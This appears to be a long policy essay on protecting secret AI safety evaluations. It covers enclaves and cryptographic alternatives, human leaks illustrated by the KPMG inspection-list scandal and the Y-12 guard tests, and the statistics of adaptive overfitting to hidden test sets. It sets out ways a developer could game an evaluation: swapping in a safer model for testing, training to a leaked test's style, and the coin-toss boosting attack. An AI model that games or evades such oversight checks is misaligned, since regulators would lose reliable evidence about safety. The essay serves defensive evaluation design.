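The pilot's model ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) needs about 1,000 gigabytes even if each takes up only one byte. The weights alone would require 13 such chips, and *Double Blind Evals* predicts that the largest models will be bigger than that. The testers would need a cluster of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, which the paper leaves for future work.

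Newer hardware makes this more practical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between several chips as well as the memory. But using several chips also gives attackers more to observe. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works, even if nobody can read them.

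In tests of agents, if the waterworks software runs outside the enclave, the model's commands and the software's replies also need protection, and the testers need to know that nobody has changed or replayed them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the evidence for Nvidia's enclaves is mainly about keeping a model's work confidential, with much less about the integrity of an agent's tool use. The simplest answer may be to put the waterworks software inside the enclave too, but both sides would then have more code to review.

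Enclaves could also allow more thorough tests than an API does. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. In this design, an auditor could record a model's internal activity, or alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes, while the enclave restricts what data leaves.

*Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, and puts the loss of computing speed below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. The 28 minutes in 2024 covered a toy test with everyone on one call, but not the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. A regulator that tests 20 models a year can't negotiate the agreements for each one from scratch.

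Standard procedures would help, and the US government is looking into them. On 27 March 2026 CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on ways to test AI while the models, data or benchmarks stay confidential. They will use PySyft, and CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement does not commit CAISI to using enclaves for its national-security tests or commit any developer to taking part.

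### Four alternatives to an enclave

The developer could hand its weights to a government facility, as companies hand NIST their face recognition software. This protects the tasks well, because they never leave the regulator's control. But *Double Blind Evals* identifies no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. The facility would need enough chips to run the model and enough security to resist a foreign intelligence service.

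Even experienced institutes are still working on security. In an October update, UK AISI (2026) described changes to its environment for testing dangerous capabilities and the work that remained. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed law requiring developers to admit evaluators could seriously weaken model security. They suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would need to trust the intermediary.

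Developer staff could instead run the test while officials watch. The officials might bring the waterworks task on a drive, have engineers disconnect a group of computers from the network, and afterward take away every drive that held the task. This would work for a model of any size and needs no new technology. But the officials can't see every copy a program makes, and the developer's engineers know their own system far better than the officials do. The method therefore depends on honest staff and on officials who know where to look.

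Encrypted computation is meant to remove the need for a trusted place. In homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. The regulator could send encrypted tasks to the developer's machines, and the weights would never have to leave them.

Secure multi-party computation instead splits each secret between computers that belong to different organisations. Suppose a task contains the number 12, and the regulator splits it into 5 and 7. One computer multiplies 5 by 3 and gets 15, and the other multiplies 7 by 3 and gets 21. The results add up to 36, which is 12 times 3, although neither computer received the 12. (Real systems use very large random numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing.) But both computers received the 3. If the 3 is one of the model's secret weights, the developer has to split it too,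 and the computers must then exchange extra messages for each multiplication.

A large language model does billions of multiplications for every word, so these methods are much slower than an enclave and probably impractical for a full test of a leading model. OpenMined observes that such techniques have for decades seemed to make this kind of cooperation possible, but practical systems have been hard to build.

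A developer could also prove mathematically that a particular model achieved a particular score. It would publish a fingerprint of the weights, run the test and produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check the calculation without seeing the weights. The regulator could then check that the model on sale has the same fingerprint, which would prevent the developer from substituting a safer version for the test. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that both schemes they reviewed assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Such a proof would therefore suit tasks that the regulator is about to retire.

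*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses an enclave for a similar purpose, with the chip's signature in place of a mathematical proof. This avoids the slow calculation but again requires trust in the hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), another system that uses Intel and Nvidia chips to certify facts about a model, explicitly excludes physical attacks from its guarantee.

| Method | Whom each side must trust | Main cost | Model size |
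|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a neutral host | The chip makers, the host and the approved code | Legal agreements and code review | One-chip model tested so far; larger ones need a protected cluster |
| Weights sent to a government facility | The developer trusts the facility's security; the regulator trusts that it received the right model | Chips, a secure building and specialist staff | Whatever the facility can run |
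| Developer staff run the test under observation | The regulator trusts the staff and its own observers | Staff time and computers taken out of normal use | Any |
| Encrypted computation | The mathematics and the software; in some versions, that the computers' owners won't collude | Very heavy computing | Probably impractical for leading models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The regulator need not trust the developer's arithmetic, but the developer sees the tasks | Heavy computing for each proof | Limited by the cost of the proof |

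A government facility is probably the strongest option for dangerous tasks, if the developer will agree to it. An enclave with a neutral host is a better compromise when the developer won't release its weights, provided outsiders can inspect all the code that handles the tasks. Observation on the developer's premises is good enough for tasks that the regulator plans to use only once.

### What an enclave leaves exposed

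An enclave protects the tasks only while they are inside it. The people who wrote and reviewed the tasks still know what they contain, and in the Gemini pilot AVERI's staff also had to read the model's responses. A leak from any of them would be as damaging as one from an API.

The result can also leak secrets. Suppose both sides approve a program that returns one percentage to the developer. If the program can report ten decimal places, a dishonest programmer could hide part of a task in the digits. Rounding to a whole number leaves only 101 possible results (0 to 100), which is less than seven bits of information, or roughly one letter of text. But even a score with no hidden data can help a developer tune its next version to the test.

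The developer, in turn, risks leaking its model's weights to the tester. AVERI needed the full responses to judge them, and long responses can hide much more information about the weights than a single percentage can. Google therefore had good reason to examine the test program before approving it.

The developer also can't watch for misuse. If a regulator tests what a model without safeguards knows about nerve agents, the answers may be dangerous, and a rogue official could use the session to collect instructions. The approved program could limit the number of prompts and the length of each answer, and the regulator could keep its own log for later inspection.

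A secure enclave also doesn't guarantee that the right model is inside. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't describe a check that the weights in the pilot matched those behind Google's public service. A regulator could have the enclave record a fingerprint of the weights and require the developer to show that the released model has the same one. Without that check, a developer could submit a more cautious model than the one it sells, even if the test tasks stay secret.

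## How do people leak secret tests?

People have to write a secret test's tasks, check them and read the results. Any of these people can leak the test, however well the regulator protects its computers.

Some people leak tests deliberately, by passing on a task, an answer or a list of what the regulator plans to test. Other leaks are careless, as when an official emails the tasks to the wrong person or describes one at a conference. A person can also carry knowledge of the test to a new employer without taking any files or meaning any harm.

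Leaks are hardest to police when people carry what they remember of a test to a new job. Suppose an official who wrote tests of dangerous requests joins a developer. She remembers that many of the requests were disguised as questions from a student or a worried farmer, and almost none as computer code. If she suggests more training on students and farmers, the model's score will rise, but it may still answer the same requests when they are disguised as code. Access logs don't record what she remembers, and a search of the training data will find no copied tasks. She may not know whether her idea came from the secret test or from ten years in the field.

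The regulator can't forbid her to use the expertise that employers hire her for. Her advice makes the public safer if it helps the model recognise every kind of disguise, but it does harm if the model improves only on the kinds included in the test, because the score then overstates how safe the model is.

### The auditors who knew where the inspectors would look

The best-documented precedent comes from accounting. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, audits public companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, inspects some of those audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. A firm that learned early which audits would be inspected could improve those and neglect the rest.

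The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted. The PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. As part of its effort to improve, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it.

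Before Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in April 2015, he copied confidential files onto a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year, the focus of each inspection, and the criteria for choosing the audits. On his first day at KPMG, new colleagues questioned him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within about a week, Sweet's superiors had the list.

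The list arrived too late to change much, because KPMG had already locked the records of all but two of the audits. But the firm used it to prepare staff for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant who was building a model to predict the following year's inspections. Knowing these criteria is the closest parallel to knowing what an AI test measures, because they could stay useful after the list had expired.

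Sweet also sent a colleague confidential notes on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank. An official who moves to an AI developer may likewise know about weaknesses in its rivals' models.

The next list came through Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, who had followed him from the PCAOB to KPMG. In March 2016 her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, angry that he had missed a promotion, called her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that he was also looking for a job at KPMG.

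This time KPMG could still edit the records, because auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final file. Its staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. To hide the reason for the reviews, a partner told colleagues that the work covered all 35 banks in an existing monitoring programme.

PCAOB inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked the money that banks set aside for bad loans. In 2016 they did not criticise its work on the general part of that allowance, and they praised two of the reviewed audits as unusually good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten replacement banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests the leak had hidden a real problem.

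In early 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list and then a final one with 47 names. Those audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more. When Sweet asked what to do with the information, Middendorf replied, "This is information that's too good not to use." But one partner whom Sweet warned suspected where the information had come from. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

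KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, where some staff had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web address. KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, and it now locks audit records within two business days.

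### How the criminal convictions collapsed

Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. The convictions therefore depended on the inspection lists being the PCAOB's property, and two later rulings undermined that claim.

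The Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) explains *Kelly v. United States* (2020), in which New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a local mayor. The Supreme Court ruled that the officials had abused regulatory power but had not set out to take government property, and that the staff time they used was only a by-product of the scheme.

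In December 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied this reasoning in *United States v. Blaszczak*. Hedge funds had received early word of what a government agency planned to pay for certain medical treatments. The court held that this information was not property, because the agency didn't sell it and could still adopt, change or drop its plans after the leak.

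Prosecutors gave up the KPMG case in July 2023, conceding in a filing on the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* form that the inspection lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The court sent the case back for dismissal that December, as the law firm King & Spalding notes. By March 2024 the trial judge had also thrown out the convictions of the four people who pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), but Holder had already served her eight months in prison.

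A test set held by a regulator is a lot like an inspection list. It costs money to produce, but the regulator uses it to check companies and doesn't sell it. Someone who leaked a test set would therefore have a strong defence against a wire fraud charge, at least in New York.

A prosecutor could reply that a leaked test stops working, while a payment rate can still take effect after it leaks. The judges in *Blaszczak* left in place an older ruling that a list of drug informants was a "thing of value" to the government, partly because its theft would disrupt investigations. A leaked test similarly disrupts the regulator's work. But the leaked inspection lists did too, and prosecutors still dropped that case. Because prosecutors conceded the point, courts have largely not tested the argument.

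The same tasks might have more legal protection if a private organization held them. The court contrasted the health agency with a newspaper publisher, which sells the information it keeps confidential. In 2025 the Second Circuit also overturned the conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles, because the jury could have convicted him over information with no commercial value to the company, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Vacates NFT “Insider Trading” Conviction in United States v. Chastain* (2025). Steptoe's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction in Crypto Insider Trading Case* reports that one judge dissented, arguing that confidential business information is property without separate proof of its value. A private auditor that sells tests could probably show that they have commercial value, but a regulator that never sells its tests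 would struggle to.

Prosecutors can also charge conspiracy to defraud the government, which doesn't have to involve property, but the KPMG jury acquitted on that charge. The SEC based its case against the firm on auditors' duty to act with integrity, so the property rulings didn't undermine it.

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could expressly criminalise more kinds of misconduct. A law that creates a secret AI test should therefore make it an offence to disclose the tasks without permission or knowingly use leaked ones, whether or not they count as property. It should also let the regulator fine a developer that asks for them.

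### The guards who won every battle

The Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee stores enriched uranium, and its guards practise against mock attackers. On 26 June 2003 they faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site manager became suspicious.

*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this affected what they did. The inspector general still judged the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

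Several current and former guards described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, and said guards had been told in advance which building and wall the attackers would target. The inspectors found these guards credible but had no documents to confirm their accounts, and two accused employees denied the allegations. The guards' employer, Wackenhut, had also helped plan the tests it took part in. The inspector general asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both.

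The manager noticed the problem because he had a prediction to compare with the result. An AI regulator could estimate a new model's score from earlier versions and public benchmarks, and check its access logs if the actual score is much higher. An unexpectedly high score would be weaker evidence of a leak than the result at Y-12, though, because AI models often improve suddenly and unevenly.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012, this time of a written test for guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it spread. Federal inspectors emailed the questions and answers to the company that ran the site so it could check their accuracy. The email was encrypted and went only to approved "Trusted Agents", but the company forwarded it to the guards' employer, where an officer sent it to shift captains as a study aid. The captains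 passed it to lieutenants, and copies reached ordinary guards. The night before the test, an inspector happened to see a copy in a patrol car, and the inspectors had to rewrite the test.

The guards' supervisors denied any intention to cheat and told investigators they hadn't noticed the heading, which read "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", according to Oak Ridge Today. The inspector general did not find their explanation credible but had no direct evidence of cheating. Even after a full investigation, it can be hard to tell whether a leak was careless or deliberate.

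A shortage of experts helped cause this leak. Federal officials at such sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check the questions, so the inspectors relied on the contractors they were testing. An AI regulator without enough biologists might make the same mistake by asking a developer's staff whether the test questions make sense. After the leak, the inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and they reviewed at least one test in person.

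### Moves between governments, evaluators and developers

Few people know how to test a leading AI model, and many of them have worked for the companies that make one. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), led it when it reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in February 2025 and is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*).

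US ethics law generally stops former federal officials from lobbying the government for a new employer on specific matters they handled personally, and senior officials must usually wait a year before lobbying their old agency. The law doesn't generally stop officials from joining a company they dealt with. These rules are mainly meant to prevent people from using old contacts to influence the government, so they do little to stop a former official from telling a new employer how a secret test works.

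People also move from AI companies to government institutes and outside evaluators. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind. Beth Barnes, who founded the outside evaluator METR, had also worked at OpenAI.

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the department replaced Burns after four days in the job because of his ties to Anthropic.

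Fall resigned after a few months. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A centre that is losing staff and has a small budget can't easily turn away every applicant who has worked for a developer.

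The public accounts of these moves include no allegation that anyone took test content to a new employer, and changing jobs doesn't suggest a leak. But the lack of an allegation is weak evidence that nothing has leaked, because test content that people carried in memory would leave little trace.

### Which precautions are worth their cost?

Splitting access limits how much any one person can leak. Wada was working on inspections of a different audit firm when he read out KPMG's list, so he may not have needed to see it. UK AISI already gives staff access only to what their role requires. A regulator could go further and let each expert see only one subject, while two or three people see the complete set. This hardly affects recruitment, but splitting access too finely makes the test worse, because someone has to notice when two experts have written nearly the same task. A team of five also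 can't be split into many groups.

Logging who opens and copies each task discourages few people from joining. A log might have caught Sweet as he copied files in bulk, but it could not have recorded Wada's phone call. When someone leaves, the regulator can also use the log to look up which tasks that person has opened.

The regulator could also put a different invented name in each reader's copy of a task, as it could in each developer's copy. If one of those names appeared in a developer's training data, the regulator would know whose copy had leaked, but not whether the reader leaked it or someone stole it. Marking copies puts few recruits off the job, but a leaker can defeat it by paraphrasing the task or comparing copies with a colleague.

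Disclosing a possible new job is easy too. The ARC Prize Foundation's rule on past and pending jobs protects against favouritism, but stepping aside from decisions does not by itself remove a person's access to the tasks. SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* reports that Holder recused herself from KPMG matters while she sought a job there. In the months before she left the PCAOB, she still sent Sweet a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection.

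A regulator should therefore suspend an official's access as soon as serious job talks begin. Some officials might hide their talks to avoid this, so the regulator should treat disclosure as routine and not as a sign of disloyalty. The rule for past jobs should be lighter. Under ARC's rule, somebody with Burns's background could not take part in decisions about either Anthropic or OpenAI. A small institute could instead let such a person write tasks for every developer's models, while a colleague decides how to test the former employer's models.

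A cooling-off period makes a departing official wait before taking certain jobs. A year's wait would have made Sweet's 2015 list worthless, though the selection criteria might have stayed useful. It would not have stopped Wada, who was still at the PCAOB when he leaked. A cooling-off period is also the precaution most likely to put recruits off, because a year away from such a fast-moving field could damage a career.

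The regulator could reduce this burden by paying people while they wait. If four experts with salaries of $200,000 left each year and each received six months' pay, the cost would be $400,000 a year, or 4% of the US centre's budget. A cheaper rule would let them start the new job immediately but bar them from training or testing models in the subjects they know from the secret test.

Finally, the regulator can stop using a departing author's tasks. This doesn't restrict the author, so it interferes with recruitment less than the other precautions do. But the regulator has to replace the tasks, and the author still remembers how the rest of the test works.

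### When the author of 60 tasks leaves

Suppose a regulator's secret test contains 400 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it refuses at least 380 of them (95%). An official who wrote 60 of the requests accepts a job at a developer. She also reviewed 40 others, according to the access log, so she has seen a quarter of the test.

If the developer's next model would normally refuse 94.5% of such requests, it should refuse about 378 and narrowly fail. If someone trains it on remembered versions of her 60 tasks and it then refuses all 60, it should still refuse about 321 of the other 340. It would then pass with a total of about 381.

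The regulator could compare the model's results on her tasks with its results on the others, but this would not show for certain whether her tasks had leaked. Even without a leak, a model that refuses 94.5% of requests would refuse all 60 of hers about one time in 30. Her tasks might also be easier than her colleagues'. Earlier models' results on the same tasks would help to show whether they are.

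The regulator would be safer dropping all 100 tasks she has seen when it tests her new employer's models. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 94.5% is about 2.2 percentage points, and with 300 it rises only to about 2.6. Both margins are larger than the half-point that separated this model from a pass, so a result this close should not decide a release by itself. The regulator can keep using the 100 tasks on other developers' models unless it has reason to think those tasks have spread, and it can compare companies on the 300 tasks they all still receive.

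The regulator also has to check which subjects the 100 tasks covered. If she wrote every task on nerve agents, dropping her tasks would leave that subject untested. At least two people should therefore write the tasks in each important subject.

None of this removes what she knows about the other 300 tasks, which may use the same disguises as hers. The regulator could ask a specialist who has never seen the test to write 50 requests in a different style. If her employer's model does much worse on the new requests than on the old tasks, and other developers' models do not, the employer may have trained its model to suit the old style. She might not be the source, since a developer can also learn a test's style from past prompts.

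A departing official and her new employer should sign an agreement before she starts. For a year, she would not work on training or testing the model's refusals in the subjects she covered, and the company would not ask her about the test or its rivals' results. The agreement has to bind the company too, because much of the pressure in the KPMG case came from the new employer. She could still do other work, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. If every departing official signs the same agreement, it does not single her out as a suspect.

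## How fast does a secret test set lose its value?

A secret test can stop being useful for three reasons. Its tasks can leak, through an API or through people. Its scores can leak information, because a developer that sees the score of each version of its model can keep whatever changes raised it. Or models can become so good at the test that their scores barely differ, as has happened with ARC-AGI-3.

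Secrecy helps only against leaks of tasks and scores. If a model has become too capable for the test, its score is accurate and the regulator needs harder tasks. But leaked tasks, leaked scores and greater capability all raise scores, so the score alone doesn't show which one caused the increase.

Leaked scores are the least obvious of the three. Somebody can use repeated scores to tune a model to a hidden test without seeing the tasks, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Even a secure enclave doesn't prevent this.

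### How far off can an honest score be?

Even an honestly earned score is partly luck, because the tasks are only a sample. A model's true score is the share of tasks it would pass if the regulator could give it every task of that kind. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a standard result to bound how far a measured score can be from the true one.

Suppose a test has n tasks, drawn independently at random, and the developers fix k models before anyone sees a score. For one model, the chance that its score is off by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2e²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to d and solving for e gives:

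e = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, every one of the k scores then lies within e of its true value. For 400 tasks and d = 0.05, e is about 7 percentage points for one model, 10 for a hundred and under 12 for a thousand. It grows slowly because k is inside a logarithm. These margins are wide because the formula has to hold at any pass rate. The usual margin of error for a single model is about 5 points at a pass rate of 50% and about 2 points at 95%.

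A regulator could give the same 400 tasks to a thousand models and still trust the scores fairly well, as long as no score influenced any of the models. That condition fails once a developer looks at one result before deciding what to submit next.

### A score of 65% from coin tosses

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that uses random guesses and their scores. Suppose a secret test has 400 yes-or-no tasks. An attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin and gets a score for each. A typical sheet will have about 8 more or 8 fewer than 200 correct answers, by luck. When a sheet scores below half, the attacker reverses every answer on it, so 192 correct answers become 208. The 100 sheets now average about 208 correct answers, or 52%.

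The attacker then lets the sheets vote on each task. On average, 52 of the 100 sheets have the right answer, and luck typically moves that number up or down by about 5. The majority is right about 65% of the time. The attacker submits the majority's answers as sheet 101 and scores about 65%, without knowing anything about the subject. On new tasks the same method would still score 50%. (Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which gives about 61%.)

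The formula for fixed models allows an error of about 10 points for 101 sheets, but the last sheet is off by 15. The formula doesn't apply to that sheet because the attacker built it from the earlier scores.

An attacker who submits k random sheets on a test with n tasks gains roughly √(k/n)/π, as long as k is well below n. Quadrupling the number of sheets doubles the gain, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. On a test with 10,000 tasks, an attacker would gain only about 3 points from 100 random sheets.

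The attacker doesn't have to see the tasks. A developer could build 100 models that each answer yes or no based on a scrambled code made from the question's wording. Even if the enclave kept every question secret, the developer could use the 100 scores to build a model that gets 65%.

Scores on a secret test can become inflated without any bad intent. If engineers try dozens of small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score on the test, some of those changes will have helped only by luck, and the score will increasingly overstate the model's ability. A regulator would notice a model that answered at random, but might not notice this.

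### Why a regulator gives away much less

A developer that releases four models a year gets only four scores a year. Even with exact scores on 400 yes-or-no tasks, the coin-tossing attack would reach only about 53% after one year and 55% after three.

Rounding scores to a whole percentage helps little, because the attacker only needs to know whether a sheet scored above or below half. If the regulator rounded to the nearest ten points, most random sheets would show 50%, but about five in a hundred would show 40% or 60%. An attacker with unlimited attempts could keep trying until those appeared, while one with four attempts would probably learn nothing. Rounding therefore works best when the regulator also limits the number of tests.

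The type of task matters too. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that this kind of overfitting becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows. In the waterworks task, a random program has practically no chance of finding the flaw, so the developer has no lucky attempts to build on. In a refusal test, the developer already knows the right answer and would instead use the scores to find out, for example, whether its latest safety training covers the disguises the regulator uses.

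Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain more generally why short reports are safer. Suppose a developer submits 12 models in turn and learns only whether each one passed. There is one possible first model. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so it has two possibilities, the third has four, and so on. The developer's plan could therefore produce at most 4,095 different models. The developer could in principle list them all before the first test, so the formula for fixed models applies with k = 4,095.

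With 400 tasks, there is a 95% probability that none of the 12 scores is off by more than the figure in the table's last column. This holds however clever the developer is, provided it learns nothing else about the tasks.

| What the developer learns after each test | Models its plan could lead to | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 9 points |
| Pass or fail | 4,095 | 12 points |
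| Score to the nearest ten points | About 300 billion | 19 points |
| Score to the nearest whole point | More than 10²² | 26 points |

These are upper limits, and the coin-tossing attack falls far short of them, but they show how each extra digit in a reported score weakens what a regulator can prove about its test. A regulator that reports only pass or fail can prove that its test is still reasonably accurate after 12 results, while one that reports whole percentages has to rely on developers not finding a much stronger attack.

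### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests in which people submit many entries and watch a public ranking. It reports a new score only if the entry beats the contestant's own previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 points and a team's entries score 70%, 71%, 66% and 74%, the team sees 70%, 70%, 70% and 74%.

This gives the coin-tossing attack little information, because only about five out of 100 random sheets will set a new record, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the rest. When Blum and Hardt tried the attack against the Ladder with 4,000 hidden answers, the error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random sheets. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a photo contest and found that the ranking hardly changed, so the Ladder did not spoil an honest competition.

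The Ladder's guarantee covers the best score so far. With exact scores, the possible error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of tasks. With the Ladder, it grows only with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, so the number of entries hardly matters, but the test still needs many tasks. For 100 entries and 400 tasks, the formula in the proof only limits the error to about 45 points, which is too loose to be useful. Lowering that limit to 10 points takes about 35,000 tasks.

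Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the weakness on small tests in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*. They attacked the Ladder with a simulated set of 120 cases, about a third of which supplied the public scores. They tried 1,000 variables with no real connection to the outcome, one at a time, kept the one that produced the last jump in the score, and repeated this ten times. The resulting model appeared to remove about 60% of the prediction error. The attack needed nearly 10,000 entries, far more than any regulator would accept. As a remedy, they suggest adding some randomness to each score.

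A contestant can also open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tasks the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator would have to count a developer, its subsidiaries and its close partners as one contestant.

For safety tests, the Ladder has a more basic problem, which is that it doesn't show when a new model is worse. This doesn't matter in a contest, where only the best entry counts, but a regulator has to know. In the example above, the third model fell to 66% and the Ladder still showed 70%. If those were refusal rates, the public report would hide a loss of safety. The regulator could keep the exact score for its own decision and give the developer only the Ladder's score, but the developer also needs to know when its new model has become less safe.

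### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout compares a model's score on the secret test with its score on a set the developer already has. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, calls its main version Thresholdout. If a regulator used it, the developer would get a practice set with the same kinds of task as the secret test. When the developer submits a model, the regulator's software compares the model's scores on the two sets. If they are close, the developer learns only that the practice score is about right. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the secret score with random noise added, and the software deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops returning results.

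Most honest submissions reveal almost nothing this way, because the practice score was right and the developer already knew it. The number of submissions the guarantee allows grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as few of them have overfitted the practice set.

Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label set by a coin toss, so no method could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst built a model from the 500 measurements that seemed most useful on both sets. With ordinary reuse of the hidden set, the model scored over 63% on it. With Thresholdout, this false improvement disappeared, and the analyst could still find a good model when the researchers added 20 measurements with a real connection to the label.

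But the proof requires far more data than the experiment used. The formula in the 2015 paper requires about 1.4 million hidden tasks to guarantee 100 answers to within 10 points, even if the budget is one. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked well with looser settings.

A regulator would also have to publish a practice set that closely matches the secret one, and developers could learn a lot about the test's style from it. A company that narrowly failed because of random noise could fairly complain. The regulator could add noise only to the feedback that developers use to improve their models, and use the exact score to decide whether a model passes. But then developers could learn something about the exact score from the decision.

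A simpler version, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. It is the closest of these methods to an ordinary pass mark. If a developer nearly always passes, there are few possible sequences of results, so another pass reveals very little about the test set.

### What happened in real contests

The website Kaggle hosts contests in which teams train models on supplied data and predict hidden answers. During a contest, Kaggle publicly ranks teams by their scores on one part of the hidden set. At the end, it picks the winner by scores on a separate part, so a team that has tuned its model to the first part should drop in the final ranking.

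In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public ranking by semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its score.

Overfitting to a hidden test set through repeated submissions turned out to be less common than theory led people to fear. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where overfitting appeared among the best entries, it typically added less than one percentage point of accuracy. The largest contest they studied in detail had about 35,000 submissions and 250,000 public test examples. Its public and private scores stayed almost identical, although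 a single attacker with that many tries at yes-or-no questions could have gained about 12 points on the public test.

A few contests did show large gaps. Three had a public or private set of 90, 100 or 209 examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and in a fifth contest the public and private parts weren't comparable. Roelofs and colleagues blamed these flaws more than repeated use of the test sets, and tentatively recommended at least 10,000 test examples. A regulator's test could have the same weakness as the seven-person contest, since 400 tasks based on 40 ideas may behave more like 40 tasks than 400.

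Later reviews broadly agree. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models chosen for their score on one set did worse on another, especially when the sets had about 1,000 examples or fewer. A test of 400 tasks is in that range, but a regulator gives out far fewer scores than Kaggle does.

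### Why ImageNet lasted

For years, researchers had chosen between models by testing them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. If this repeated use had made the scores unreliable, newer models should have done much worse on new pictures than on the old ones.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, though years of tuning to the old pictures would have made them lose more.

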